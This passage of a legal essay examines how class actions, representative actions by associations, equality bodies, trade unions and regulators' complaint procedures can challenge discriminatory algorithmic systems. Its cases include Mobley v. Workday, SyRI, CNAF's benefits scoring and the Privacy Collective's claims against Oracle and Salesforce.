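A class action in Idaho successfully challenged the formula that the state's Medicaid programme used to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some people's budgets fell sharply, the state refused to explain its calculations, calling the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action covering about 4,000 people.

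In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting people's budgets when its notices did not properly explain why. That order alone might have led only to clearer notices about the same budgets. But in March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula itself was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The plaintiffs' lawyer later said that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records before building the formula, and that the remaining data were still poor.

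The class had two advantages over the housing company's applicants. The Constitution requires a state to use fair procedures when it cuts Medicaid benefits, so the lawyers could challenge the formula as unreliable without showing that it burdened one group more than another. The state also knew whose budgets the formula had set, which made it easy to identify the class members.

### Mobley v. Workday

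Neither advantage exists in *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American group lawsuit over AI in hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he received rejection emails outside business hours and within an hour of applying.

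Mobley sued Workday, the software's supplier, rather than an employer that had turned him down. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. In July 2024 she rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and had discriminated intentionally, but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, Workday could be liable if employers had delegated the work of rejecting applicants to its software. It would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if the software merely applied criteria the employers had chosen. The ruling in effect allowed suppliers to be held liable without a new law, but only if their software takes part in the decision.

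Mobley's own rejections were enough to start the case but could not prove it. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness's testimony. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, someone who applied 100 times would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected every time. Among ten million people who each applied for 100 jobs, more than 3,500 would be rejected every time even without discrimination.

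### The "unified policy"

In his February 2025 *Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification of Collective Action*, Mobley asked the court to let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age claim. Lin agreed on 16 May and explained her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

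The judge found that Mobley had identified a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The same evidence could show how the system worked and whether it disadvantaged people over 40, so the claims would "rise and fall together". She took that phrase from an appeals court ruling about San Francisco police officers, and also cited the remark in *Dukes* about biased tests.

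Workday objected that it did not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought an applicant marked "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, and left the two sides to work out the cutoff.

Workday also argued that employers could switch the AI features off, so there was no uniform policy. Lin replied that the collective included only people whom the features had assessed. She compared possible differences in the effect between employers to a case against Costco, in which the court accepted nationwide statistics even though some of the company's regions showed no sign of discrimination.

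The applicants also had different qualifications, and some had received interviews or offers. Lin held that they could still seek an order to change the system, because their injury was having to compete on unequal terms. They did not have to show that they would otherwise have got the job, although a claim for damages might depend on that. By the same reasoning, the members of group B could seek a new rule without finding out which of them were among the 360.

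Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software, and warned that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin wrote, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." She was applying a lenient test, however. The only direct effect of preliminary certification was to let the plaintiffs send notices, so she did not weigh Workday's evidence or decide whether its tools discriminated. Workday could ask her to reconsider certification after discovery.

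In July 2025 she extended the collective to people assessed by tools from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, and more than 15,000 did. Even if only ten million people were eligible, about one in 670 joined. A class action would include the rest automatically.

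### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs also wanted to bring a class action on their other claims. Their motion was due on 16 January 2026, but a week before the deadline, their lawyers asked for another six months. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not subpoenaed any of them. Lin questioned whether they could adequately represent the class without changing their approach or bringing in other lawyers.

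Her concern was justified, because most people in a class never meet the lawyers whose mistakes may cause them to lose their claims. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers denied the delays were unreasonable and said that the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, was among those in "serious discussions" about joining them.

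More diligent lawyers would still have had trouble getting the data. In 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably retrieve applicants' records, because its contracts let it disclose them under a court order. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that this clause did not give Workday legal control of its customers' data, and refused to make it produce the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers had already responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort this out together.

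She also ruled that the plaintiffs could not see Workday's bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but she held that this did not waive the privilege. She ordered Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, however, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

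Maatman and his co-authors, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. This makes sense for the companies, but it means a supplier could find that its tool harms older applicants and not tell them. A legal duty to publish an audit, such as New York City's, at least makes some of the figures public.

### Which laws cover Workday

Workday also argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had reached that conclusion in other cases. On 6 March 2026 Lin disagreed with them, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view that the law covers applicants.

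The judge later refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She thought an appeal at that stage would not move the case forward. Her refusal leaves the 15,000 people in the collective at some risk, because they could win at trial and then lose on appeal if the court finds that the federal law never covered them.

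California law may provide another route. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. If so, the Act could apply to its conduct there even when the rejected applicant lives in another state. Lin also relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that made an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination. One state's law might therefore protect applicants across the country if the supplier is based in that state.

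In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor, pursue a claim that the software can screen out people with health problems by relying on "proxy indicators". Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. People with such gaps are themselves a segment. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

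### The filings of autumn 2026

The plaintiffs filed their motion for class certification on 14 September 2026. They argue that Workday uses information about employers' existing workforces to train its AI to recognise desirable applicants, so the AI may reproduce old biases. If they prove this, it would partly answer the objection that each customer uses the software differently, because the training method would be common to all customers. Workday denies the allegation. The plaintiffs also point out that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race to the software.

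Workday responded with two filings on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the proposed classes, which allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

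The differences between the features are a good reason not to treat them as one system, but Lin could divide the class into a subclass for each feature. The differences between customers are harder to deal with, because combining their figures can be misleading. Suppose one employer's settings give a "strong" match to half of all applicants and another's to a tenth, regardless of age. If 200 older people apply to the first employer and 800 to the second, 180 of the 1,000 older applicants will get a "strong" match. If 800 younger people apply to the first and 200 to the second, 420 of the 1,000 younger applicants will. The combined impact ratio is 0.43, although neither employer's settings treat older people differently.

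An expert can avoid this mistake by comparing older and younger applicants for the same job and combining the results from thousands of jobs. The court would need a lot of data, but not thousands of separate trials.

The lack of age data is a more serious problem. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested estimating age from graduation years, but Workday had pointed out that the plaintiffs sometimes left signs of their age off their applications. Even if Lin accepts that there was a single policy, the plaintiffs need some measure of age to show that the tools disadvantage older applicants.

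Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI ever assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. The objection is fair, because the definition of the collective requires that the AI assessed them. But an applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether software scored her, and the records that would show this belong to employers she may have applied to years ago.

Workday also points out, less persuasively, that the people who joined report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is to be expected, since people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have plenty to report. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. If the gap were just as large where the features were off, the software would probably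 not be the cause.

As of early December 2026, Lin had not ruled on either side's motion, and she is due to hear both on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually.

### Arbitration and legal costs

Many people give up the right to bring a group lawsuit before any dispute arises, by accepting terms that require them to take disputes to a private arbitrator one person at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). If the housing company put a clause like this in its application form, the woman who scored 585 would have to bring her case alone. The arbitrator could review her file but could not order a new rule for the other 1,159.

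A court may refuse to enforce terms that people had no fair chance to notice. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a dispute about automatic renewals of SuperGrok, a subscription sold by the AI company xAI, because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. A company can solve that problem by making the notice easier to see.

Some lawyers have responded to these clauses by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. The company usually has to pay a fee for each claim, so it may prefer to settle. But arbitration is mostly private, and a settlement produces no public ruling on the policy.

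A group lawsuit is also expensive, even though it costs little per member. The lawyers usually pay for experts and data themselves and recover the money only if they win or settle. In a case like Mobley's, they may have to subpoena hundreds of employers and combine records kept in different formats. So they will prefer cases with many members and large potential damages. The housing company's 1,500 applicants with short credit histories are a small group with no clear legal claim, so they would struggle to find a lawyer.

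### The executive order of April 2025

Until recently, plaintiffs in these cases could hope for federal help. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday tried to have his case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The agency relied on AI guidance that it later deleted.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review their pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on it. Within months, the EEOC issued its instruction to close most such investigations.

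Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII and the laws on age discrimination and housing, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has recognised it in the other two laws. If the EEOC closes a worker's complaint, the worker can generally go to court within 90 days of receiving the agency's notice, but without the evidence that a full investigation might have produced.

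The loss of federal lawsuits matters too, because the EEOC can sue on behalf of a group without asking a court to certify a class, so it would avoid the certification obstacles that Mobley's lawyers face. Arbitration clauses would not stop the agency either, since it has not signed any.

The order leaves a larger gap where private individuals cannot sue. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many schools and hospitals. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that only the government could enforce the disparate-impact rules made under Title VI. If federal agencies stop enforcing them, a patient harmed by a hospital's scoring model would have to rely on another law.

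Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, predicted in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* that federal agencies would bring few or no new cases of this kind, and that state agencies and private plaintiffs would bring more. Mobley's case fits the prediction. His lawyers added age, race and sex claims under California law after the order. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes later support from AARP, an advocacy group for older people. But state laws may also be at risk, because the order told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides those that impose disparate-impact liability.

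## Challenges brought by organisations and public bodies

An American class action can't begin until somebody who was refused a flat learns that software was involved and finds a lawyer. In Europe, a consumer association, a trade union or an equality body can often challenge the rule behind the refusal without being an applicant itself, and sometimes without naming one. It can usually ask a court to stop the practice. Compensation for the refused applicants is harder to get, because somebody has to identify them and, in many countries, find out whether they want to take part.

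### Three EU laws

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person instruct a non-profit body that works on data protection to complain to a regulator or sue on their behalf, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. Article 80(2) lets each member state allow such bodies to complain and sue without this instruction, known as a mandate, but it does not cover compensation claims.

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, covers consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Member states designate "qualified entities", often consumer associations, which can sue businesses for breaking any of the EU laws listed in an annex, including the GDPR. An entity can get an order to stop the infringement without a mandate from consumers and without proving that anybody lost money or that the business was at fault. Each member state chooses an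 opt-in or opt-out system for compensation, but people who live in another country must opt in.

The AI Act has no collective procedure of its own, but Article 110 adds it to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive, so qualified entities can also sue over breaches of the Act. For now they have little to rely on apart from the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, because the main duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

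| Law | Who can sue | Order to stop | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 80(1) | A non-profit body with a mandate | Yes | Yes, if national law allows |
| GDPR Article 80(2) | A non-profit body without a mandate, if national law allows | Yes | Not under this article, and courts disagree on whether national law can add it |
| Representative Actions Directive | A qualified entity, on behalf of consumers | Yes, without a mandate | Yes, by opt-in or opt-out |
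| AI Act Article 110 | The same entities, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes, without a mandate | Yes, by opt-in or opt-out |

By September 2026 every member state except Spain had written the directive into national law, according to BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026). Spain's parliament had postponed its deadline for amendments 53 times.

People looking for a home are consumers, so a tenants' association with the right designation could sue the housing company without finding a refused applicant. It would still have to show that the company broke one of the listed laws, and a low pass rate for group B does not in itself breach the GDPR.

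### Games on Facebook

In the leading case on mandates, Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) sued Facebook over the free games in its App Centre. Facebook told users there that by playing a game they allowed its maker to collect personal data and post on their behalf. No user had asked vzbv to sue, and vzbv did not claim that Facebook had harmed anyone in particular.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20), the EU's Court of Justice held on 28 April 2022 that Article 80(2) allows national law to permit such a case. The association did not have to identify a victim beforehand and could instead point to a group of identifiable people whose rights the practice was liable to affect. This suits a complaint about a rule that applies to many people in the same way, as it did here, where everyone who opened the App Centre saw the same screen.

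A second judgment, in July 2024, confirmed that vzbv could sue over what Facebook had failed to tell users. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for vzbv in March 2025, more than twelve years after Facebook had presented the games in that form.

The federation is now challenging a sentence from Facebook's 2015 registration page, "Facebook is and remains free". German courts dismissed the case because users paid no money. On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that handing over personal data for commercial use should count as payment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data*, 2026). Her opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

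### Whether compensation needs a mandate

Nikiforov (2026), a legal scholar writing on the blog Transformative Private Law, argues that an association cannot lawfully claim compensation for GDPR breaches without a mandate. Article 80(2) omits compensation, and the GDPR's preamble says that a body may not claim it without the person's mandate. He argues that the later directive does not change this, because the GDPR takes precedence on data protection.

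Since January 2020, a Dutch act known as WAMCA has let a foundation or association claim damages for a whole group, and the result binds every member living in the Netherlands who does not opt out. *Applied country report the Netherlands* (2024) acknowledges some debate but concludes that Article 80 of the GDPR does not prevent such claims. It notes that the Amsterdam District Court reached the same conclusion in a 2023 case against TikTok, and that the annex to the Representative Actions Directive lists the GDPR. Another contribution to Transformative Private Law argues that the GDPR is flexible enough for full collective compensation, and that individual claims are a poor substitute because the sums are small and people often do not know that anyone has broken the law.

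A Dutch foundation accuses Amazon of illegally collecting and selling its users' data, and wants compensation for about five million account holders. In August 2025 the Rotterdam District Court referred five questions to the Court of Justice, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025). In the fourth and fifth, the Rotterdam court asks whether the GDPR rules out a national law that lets an association claim damages without instructions from the people concerned, and whether it matters that those people get two chances to opt out. The case was still pending in August 2026.

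The Court's answer could greatly affect how much Amazon has to pay. *Foundation sues Amazon for massive privacy violations* (NL Times, 2023) reports the foundation's statement that judges had awarded between €250 and €2,000 in earlier individual cases. At €250 each, five million people would receive a total of €1.25 billion. If the Court requires mandates and 2 per cent of them sign up, the total would be €25 million.

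The UK never adopted the GDPR's optional Article 80(2), and its Supreme Court has closed another route. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sued for about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. The court held that he could not claim the same sum for everyone without proving what had happened to each of them. It added that he could have sought a declaration that Google broke the law, which individuals might then have relied on in their own claims.

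A ruling against a practice can help individuals make their own claims. According to BEUC, an Austrian consumer association announced in June 2026 that the country's Supreme Court had struck down 14 of the 15 Ryanair fee clauses the association had challenged. It also published a template letter for passengers to reclaim their money. Refused applicants in group B would find it harder to claim because, unlike a passenger who paid €55 to check in at the airport, they cannot tell what they lost under the rule.

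### The Privacy Collective and its likes

Even where the law allows an opt-out claim, a court must decide whether the organisation is fit to bring it. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce in 2020 on behalf of ten million internet users. It alleges that they used cookies to profile people for targeted advertising without valid consent. It wants at least €500 for each person, or €5 billion, and Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) reports that the foundation seeks this sum from each company.

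Dutch law requires such an organisation to be representative, taking into account its supporters and the size of the claims. The foundation had put a button on its website that let visitors "like" the case. The Amsterdam District Court found this insufficient and dismissed the case. The Court of Appeal revived it in June 2024, saying it was enough that a "not insignificant number" of the people affected supported the action.

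On 17 July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court held that this standard was too low. A judgment will bind everyone in the group who does not opt out, so a large enough proportion of them must support the case. The court set no percentage. It said that members or registered supporters are useful evidence but not essential, and that if they form a balanced cross-section of the group, a judge can infer wider support. Backing from other organisations also counts. The court found that the Court of Appeal should have examined whether the likes were anonymous and whether they came from people the foundation represents. LAGRO's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) concludes that associations will now need concrete evidence and figures.

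The Hague Court of Appeal must now reconsider whether the foundation is representative enough, using the facts at the time of its own decision, so the foundation can still gather better evidence, perhaps by surveying randomly chosen internet users. The court must also decide whether the claims for financial loss are similar enough to hear together. If the foundation passes, the case returns to the Amsterdam District Court, which must then consider the mandate question from the Amazon case. After six years, no court has decided whether Oracle and Salesforce broke the law.

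The court had good reason to want more than anonymous clicks before letting a foundation bind ten million people. But the test will be hardest to meet for people who don't know that a system has grouped them, such as the 1,500 housing applicants with short credit histories, because they can hardly support a case they don't know concerns them.

### Groups that exist only inside a model

Nikiforov's larger argument concerns such segments, which he calls inferred groups. A model creates them by labelling people, for example as "likely defaulters" or "susceptible users", and their membership can change whenever the model does. He distinguishes them from organised groups, such as associations and minorities, and from vulnerable groups that the law singles out, such as children.

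In his view, none of the three EU laws fully protects these people. The AI Act recognises risks to "groups of persons" but gives such groups no procedure of their own. The Representative Actions Directive protects only consumers, which leaves out workers scored by an employer, students ranked by a university and welfare recipients flagged for fraud by software. The GDPR covers all of these people as individuals, but they must usually be identified before they can receive compensation. He concludes that an order to stop can benefit an inferred group, but compensation seldom will.

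His argument is strongest for workers and benefit recipients. It is weaker for the housing company's applicants, who are consumers and gave the company their names and addresses. The company also knows which applicants its model marked down for a short credit history, so a court could define the group as those applicants and order the company to list them. An inferred group may be easier to list than a neighbourhood, provided the company keeps its records and somebody outside it knows what to ask for.

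But listing them would not win the case, because a landlord is generally allowed to prefer tenants with long credit histories. Nikiforov accepts that the obstacle is sometimes the substance of the law rather than its procedure, particularly when a system harms people without processing data about them. For example, residents whose quiet street fills with traffic because of a navigation app could have a representative association and a generous funder, and still have no right for the association to enforce. Tennison, in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, reports that lawyers found both kinds of gap in the UK: weaker protection for people whose data a system does not use, and limits on who can sue.

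Nikiforov recommends opt-out claims, easier tests of representativeness and separate categories of compensation for different degrees of harm. He cited the likes in the Oracle case as a model for easier tests of representativeness, but the Supreme Court's ruling has now undermined that model. The compensation categories remain useful. A court could award one sum to everyone in group B for having faced an unlawful rule and a larger sum to those whom a corrected model would accept, if national law recognised both harms as damage.

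### Challenges to government rules

Benefit recipients have no claim under the consumer directive, but organisations have challenged welfare systems directly under public law and human rights law. The best-known case was about SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Authorities had used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups led by NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

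On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and nobody had a duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court could not check whether the system discriminated, and it counted this lack of transparency against the state. It declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

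An individual could hardly have won that case, because the people SyRI flagged did not know they had been flagged. But the judgment awarded no compensation and left the government free to try again with better safeguards. The Dutch parliament has since passed a wider law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public and private bodies.

French organisations are challenging a similar system. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, scores recipients on the risk that they have been overpaid and uses the scores to decide whom to investigate. According to the European Network Against Racism's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, the system analyses data on 32 million people and calculates 13 million scores a month. In versions of the system that campaigners obtained, low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged area raised a recipient's score.

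Fifteen organisations first asked CNAF to abandon the system. It did not answer, and French law treated its silence as a refusal from 16 September 2024, according to the English text of the application (Amnesty International, 2024). This gave them a decision to challenge, and on 15 October they asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul it. They rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, according to EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

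The coalition has since obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects, according to Solidaires, a federation of trade unions. According to a brief available from the migrants' rights group Gisti, CNAF published a new version of the algorithm on 15 January 2026, five days before filing its latest defence, while still arguing that the code of the current version should stay secret. CNAF describes the new model as a statistical aid for choosing whom to check. An agency that keeps replacing its model can force challengers to prove their case again, so they do better to contest features that stay the same across versions, such as scoring people on poverty.

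The organisations challenging CNAF's scoring algorithm expected a hearing in spring 2026 and want the French court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December. The Conseil d'État is at least willing to give broad orders. In May 2026, after several organisations sued, it told the state to guarantee foreign residents normal access to its online platform, according to its *Public services*.

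In Britain, an organisation can seek judicial review if it has a "sufficient interest" in the matter. With support from Foxglove, a non-profit that brings cases about technology, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants used this route to challenge a Home Office tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green. The tool used nationality as a factor. Applicants from a secret list of countries were more likely to get a red rating, which led to closer scrutiny and more refusals. The two organisations also argued that the tool reinforced itself, because past refusals counted against later applicants of the same nationality.

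The Home Office withdrew the tool on 7 August 2020, before a hearing, and promised to redesign it. It did not accept the allegations. The challengers got what they wanted within months, but no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful, so another department with a similar tool has no judgment to follow. The withdrawal also did not reopen earlier refusals.

The charity Pregnant Then Screwed challenged the formula for the government's pandemic grants to self-employed people and lost in court. The government based each grant on a person's average profits over up to three years, including years in which women had taken maternity leave. A woman who made £30,000 in two of those years and £6,000 in the year she had a baby received a grant based on £22,000. In November 2021 the Court of Appeal accepted that the formula put women at a disadvantage, but held that it was justified because the government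 had needed a simple scheme that it could set up quickly using existing tax records.

### Equality bodies and trade unions

Most European countries have a public body that deals with discrimination. An organisation can often ask it to examine a practice even when no victim could complain. This happened with job advertisements on Facebook, where a woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic has nothing to appeal against and doesn't know she missed it.

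The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's advertising algorithm by placing job advertisements without asking it to favour either sex. In the Netherlands, Facebook showed an advertisement for receptionists overwhelmingly to women and one for mechanics overwhelmingly to men. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex. It held Meta responsible for checking the effects of its own algorithm and said that Meta had not justified those effects.

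The institute's findings are not binding, and it cannot fine a company or award damages. However, a later claimant can show a court the institute's reasoned opinion. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about Meta's job advertisements later in 2025, and it too could only make recommendations.

Finland gives its authorities stronger powers. *Naming something collective does not make it so* (Hakkarainen, 2021) describes how a credit company refused a man credit because of a score based on features such as his gender, age and place of residence. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who has the power to take up wider issues, took his case to a tribunal, which found unlawful discrimination. The tribunal prohibited the company from using the method and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

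Equality bodies may soon bring more of these cases. Two EU directives required member states to let them take part in court proceedings by June 2026, in at least one of three ways: suing for victims, supporting victims who sue, or suing in their own name. In a country that only lets them support victims, a victim will still have to bring the case.

Trade unions can fill some of the gap for workers. In Bologna, unions challenged an algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to decide which riders could book the best shifts. The algorithm lowered a rider's ranking for missing a shift without considering the reason, so riders who were ill or on strike could be penalised in the same way as those who had no good reason. In December 2020 the court found this discriminatory. It ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions rather than to the riders, so nobody had to calculate how much work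 each rider had lost.

Hakkarainen uses both cases to argue that ordinary procedures do not suit groups created by algorithms, and favours more collective oversight before anyone uses a system. The Finnish and Italian rulings show that challenges can also succeed after a system is in use. But the Finnish case depended on somebody complaining about a refusal, and the Bologna riders already had unions and could see their own rankings fall.

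### Complaints, super-complaints and inquiries

Going to a regulator costs less than going to court. A non-profit body can file a GDPR complaint for people who instruct it, or without instructions where national law allows. Article 85 of the AI Act is broader, because it lets any person or organisation with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't require a decision on it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a complainant can take a regulator to court for failing to deal with a complaint.

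In some fields, the UK has a stronger procedure called a super-complaint. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer bodies designated by ministers can complain to the Competition and Markets Authority that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Neither the consumer body nor the authority needs to find an individual victim.

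Citizens Advice, a charity, used the procedure in September 2018 to complain that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones for insurance, mortgages, savings, mobile phones and broadband. It estimated the cost at £4.1 billion a year. The authority largely agreed in its response that December. The financial regulator then found that insurers were using complex pricing methods to raise prices for people who were unlikely to switch. Since January 2022, the regulator has banned home and motor insurers from quoting an existing customer more than an equivalent new one.

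Those customers were an inferred group in Nikiforov's sense, since few of them are likely to have known that an insurer had predicted they would stay. They got a new rule without forming an association, opting in or proving what each had lost. But the charity could only demand an answer, and the change depended on a regulator that agreed with it and had the power to rewrite the rule. The ban also did not refund what loyal customers had already paid.

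Similar procedures exist for policing and, since the end of 2025, for online safety. There is no such procedure for data protection, so a tenants' charity that asked the Information Commissioner to look at the housing company could not insist on a reply within 90 days.

Some ombudsmen can begin an inquiry without a complaint, including the European Ombudsman, who covers EU institutions, and the ombudsmen for Wales and Northern Ireland. In 2021 the Northern Ireland ombudsman used this power to examine how officials assessed claims for disability benefits, and found that they had repeatedly failed to seek and use medical evidence. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who covers UK government departments, can investigate only after a member of parliament passes on a complaint.

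An inquiry of this kind still depends on honest answers. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt on his own initiative in 2017. He recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not decide whether income averaging was lawful. The government cited his report in defence of the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office.

### Whom the representatives answer to

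Nobody in group B chose the tenants' association, and its priorities may differ from theirs. Suppose the housing company offers in negotiations either to lower the threshold to 560 or to predict only unpaid rent. Lowering the threshold would let in 800 more people from group A and 220 more from group B. Predicting only unpaid rent would let in 160 more from group A and 300 more from group B. An association whose members mostly belong to group A might well choose the lower threshold, even though it had sued because of the disparity.

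Dutch politicians from the SGP, a conservative Christian party, make a broader version of the complaint in a paper published by the government's Officiële bekendmakingen. They argue that many people do not feel represented by groups claiming to act in the public interest, and that such questions belong in parliament. In 2023 a majority of the lower house asked the government to explore stricter requirements for such groups, according to another document from Officiële bekendmakingen.

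English judges have some sympathy with this. In 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group with very broad aims, lacked standing in a case about public appointments, but that the Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, had standing to argue that the government had neglected its equality duty. It is sensible to require expertise in the subject, but popularity is a worse test because a rule that burdens a small minority may suit most people. Parliament also can't object to a rule it has never seen, and SyRI's risk model was secret.

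The second objection is about money. Salesforce's appeal, extracted in De Rechtspraak's *Uittreksel procesinleiding Salesforce* (2024), says that The Privacy Collective was set up for this one case and that its commercial funder would receive 10 to 25 per cent of a €10 billion claim, or €1 billion to €2.5 billion. Salesforce has an obvious interest in discrediting the foundation, but a funder with so much at stake might press for an early settlement that suited the funder better than it suited internet users.

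Dutch law is meant to prevent this. Directors may not seek a profit, and the organisation must publish information about itself and keep enough control over the case. The Representative Actions Directive also forbids funders to influence decisions against consumers' interests or to fund a case against their own competitor. Courts do check funding arrangements. In May 2026, the Amsterdam District Court examined a privacy case that a foundation called SOMI had brought against X. Houthoff reports that the court learned the funding also covered SOMI's other cases in several countries, and asked how much control the foundation had kept.

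Commercial funders prefer cases with large damages, as do the lawyers who bring American class actions. Organisations that want only a court order can sue without commercial funding, but they then need donations, public money or lawyers who will work for low fees.

Businesses add that making claims easier to bring encourages abusive ones. *Collective Action in the Netherlands*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, estimates that growing litigation could cut the value of 31 Dutch companies by up to €5.5 billion. This figure is a projection based on the think tank's high-growth scenario and draws on American evidence.

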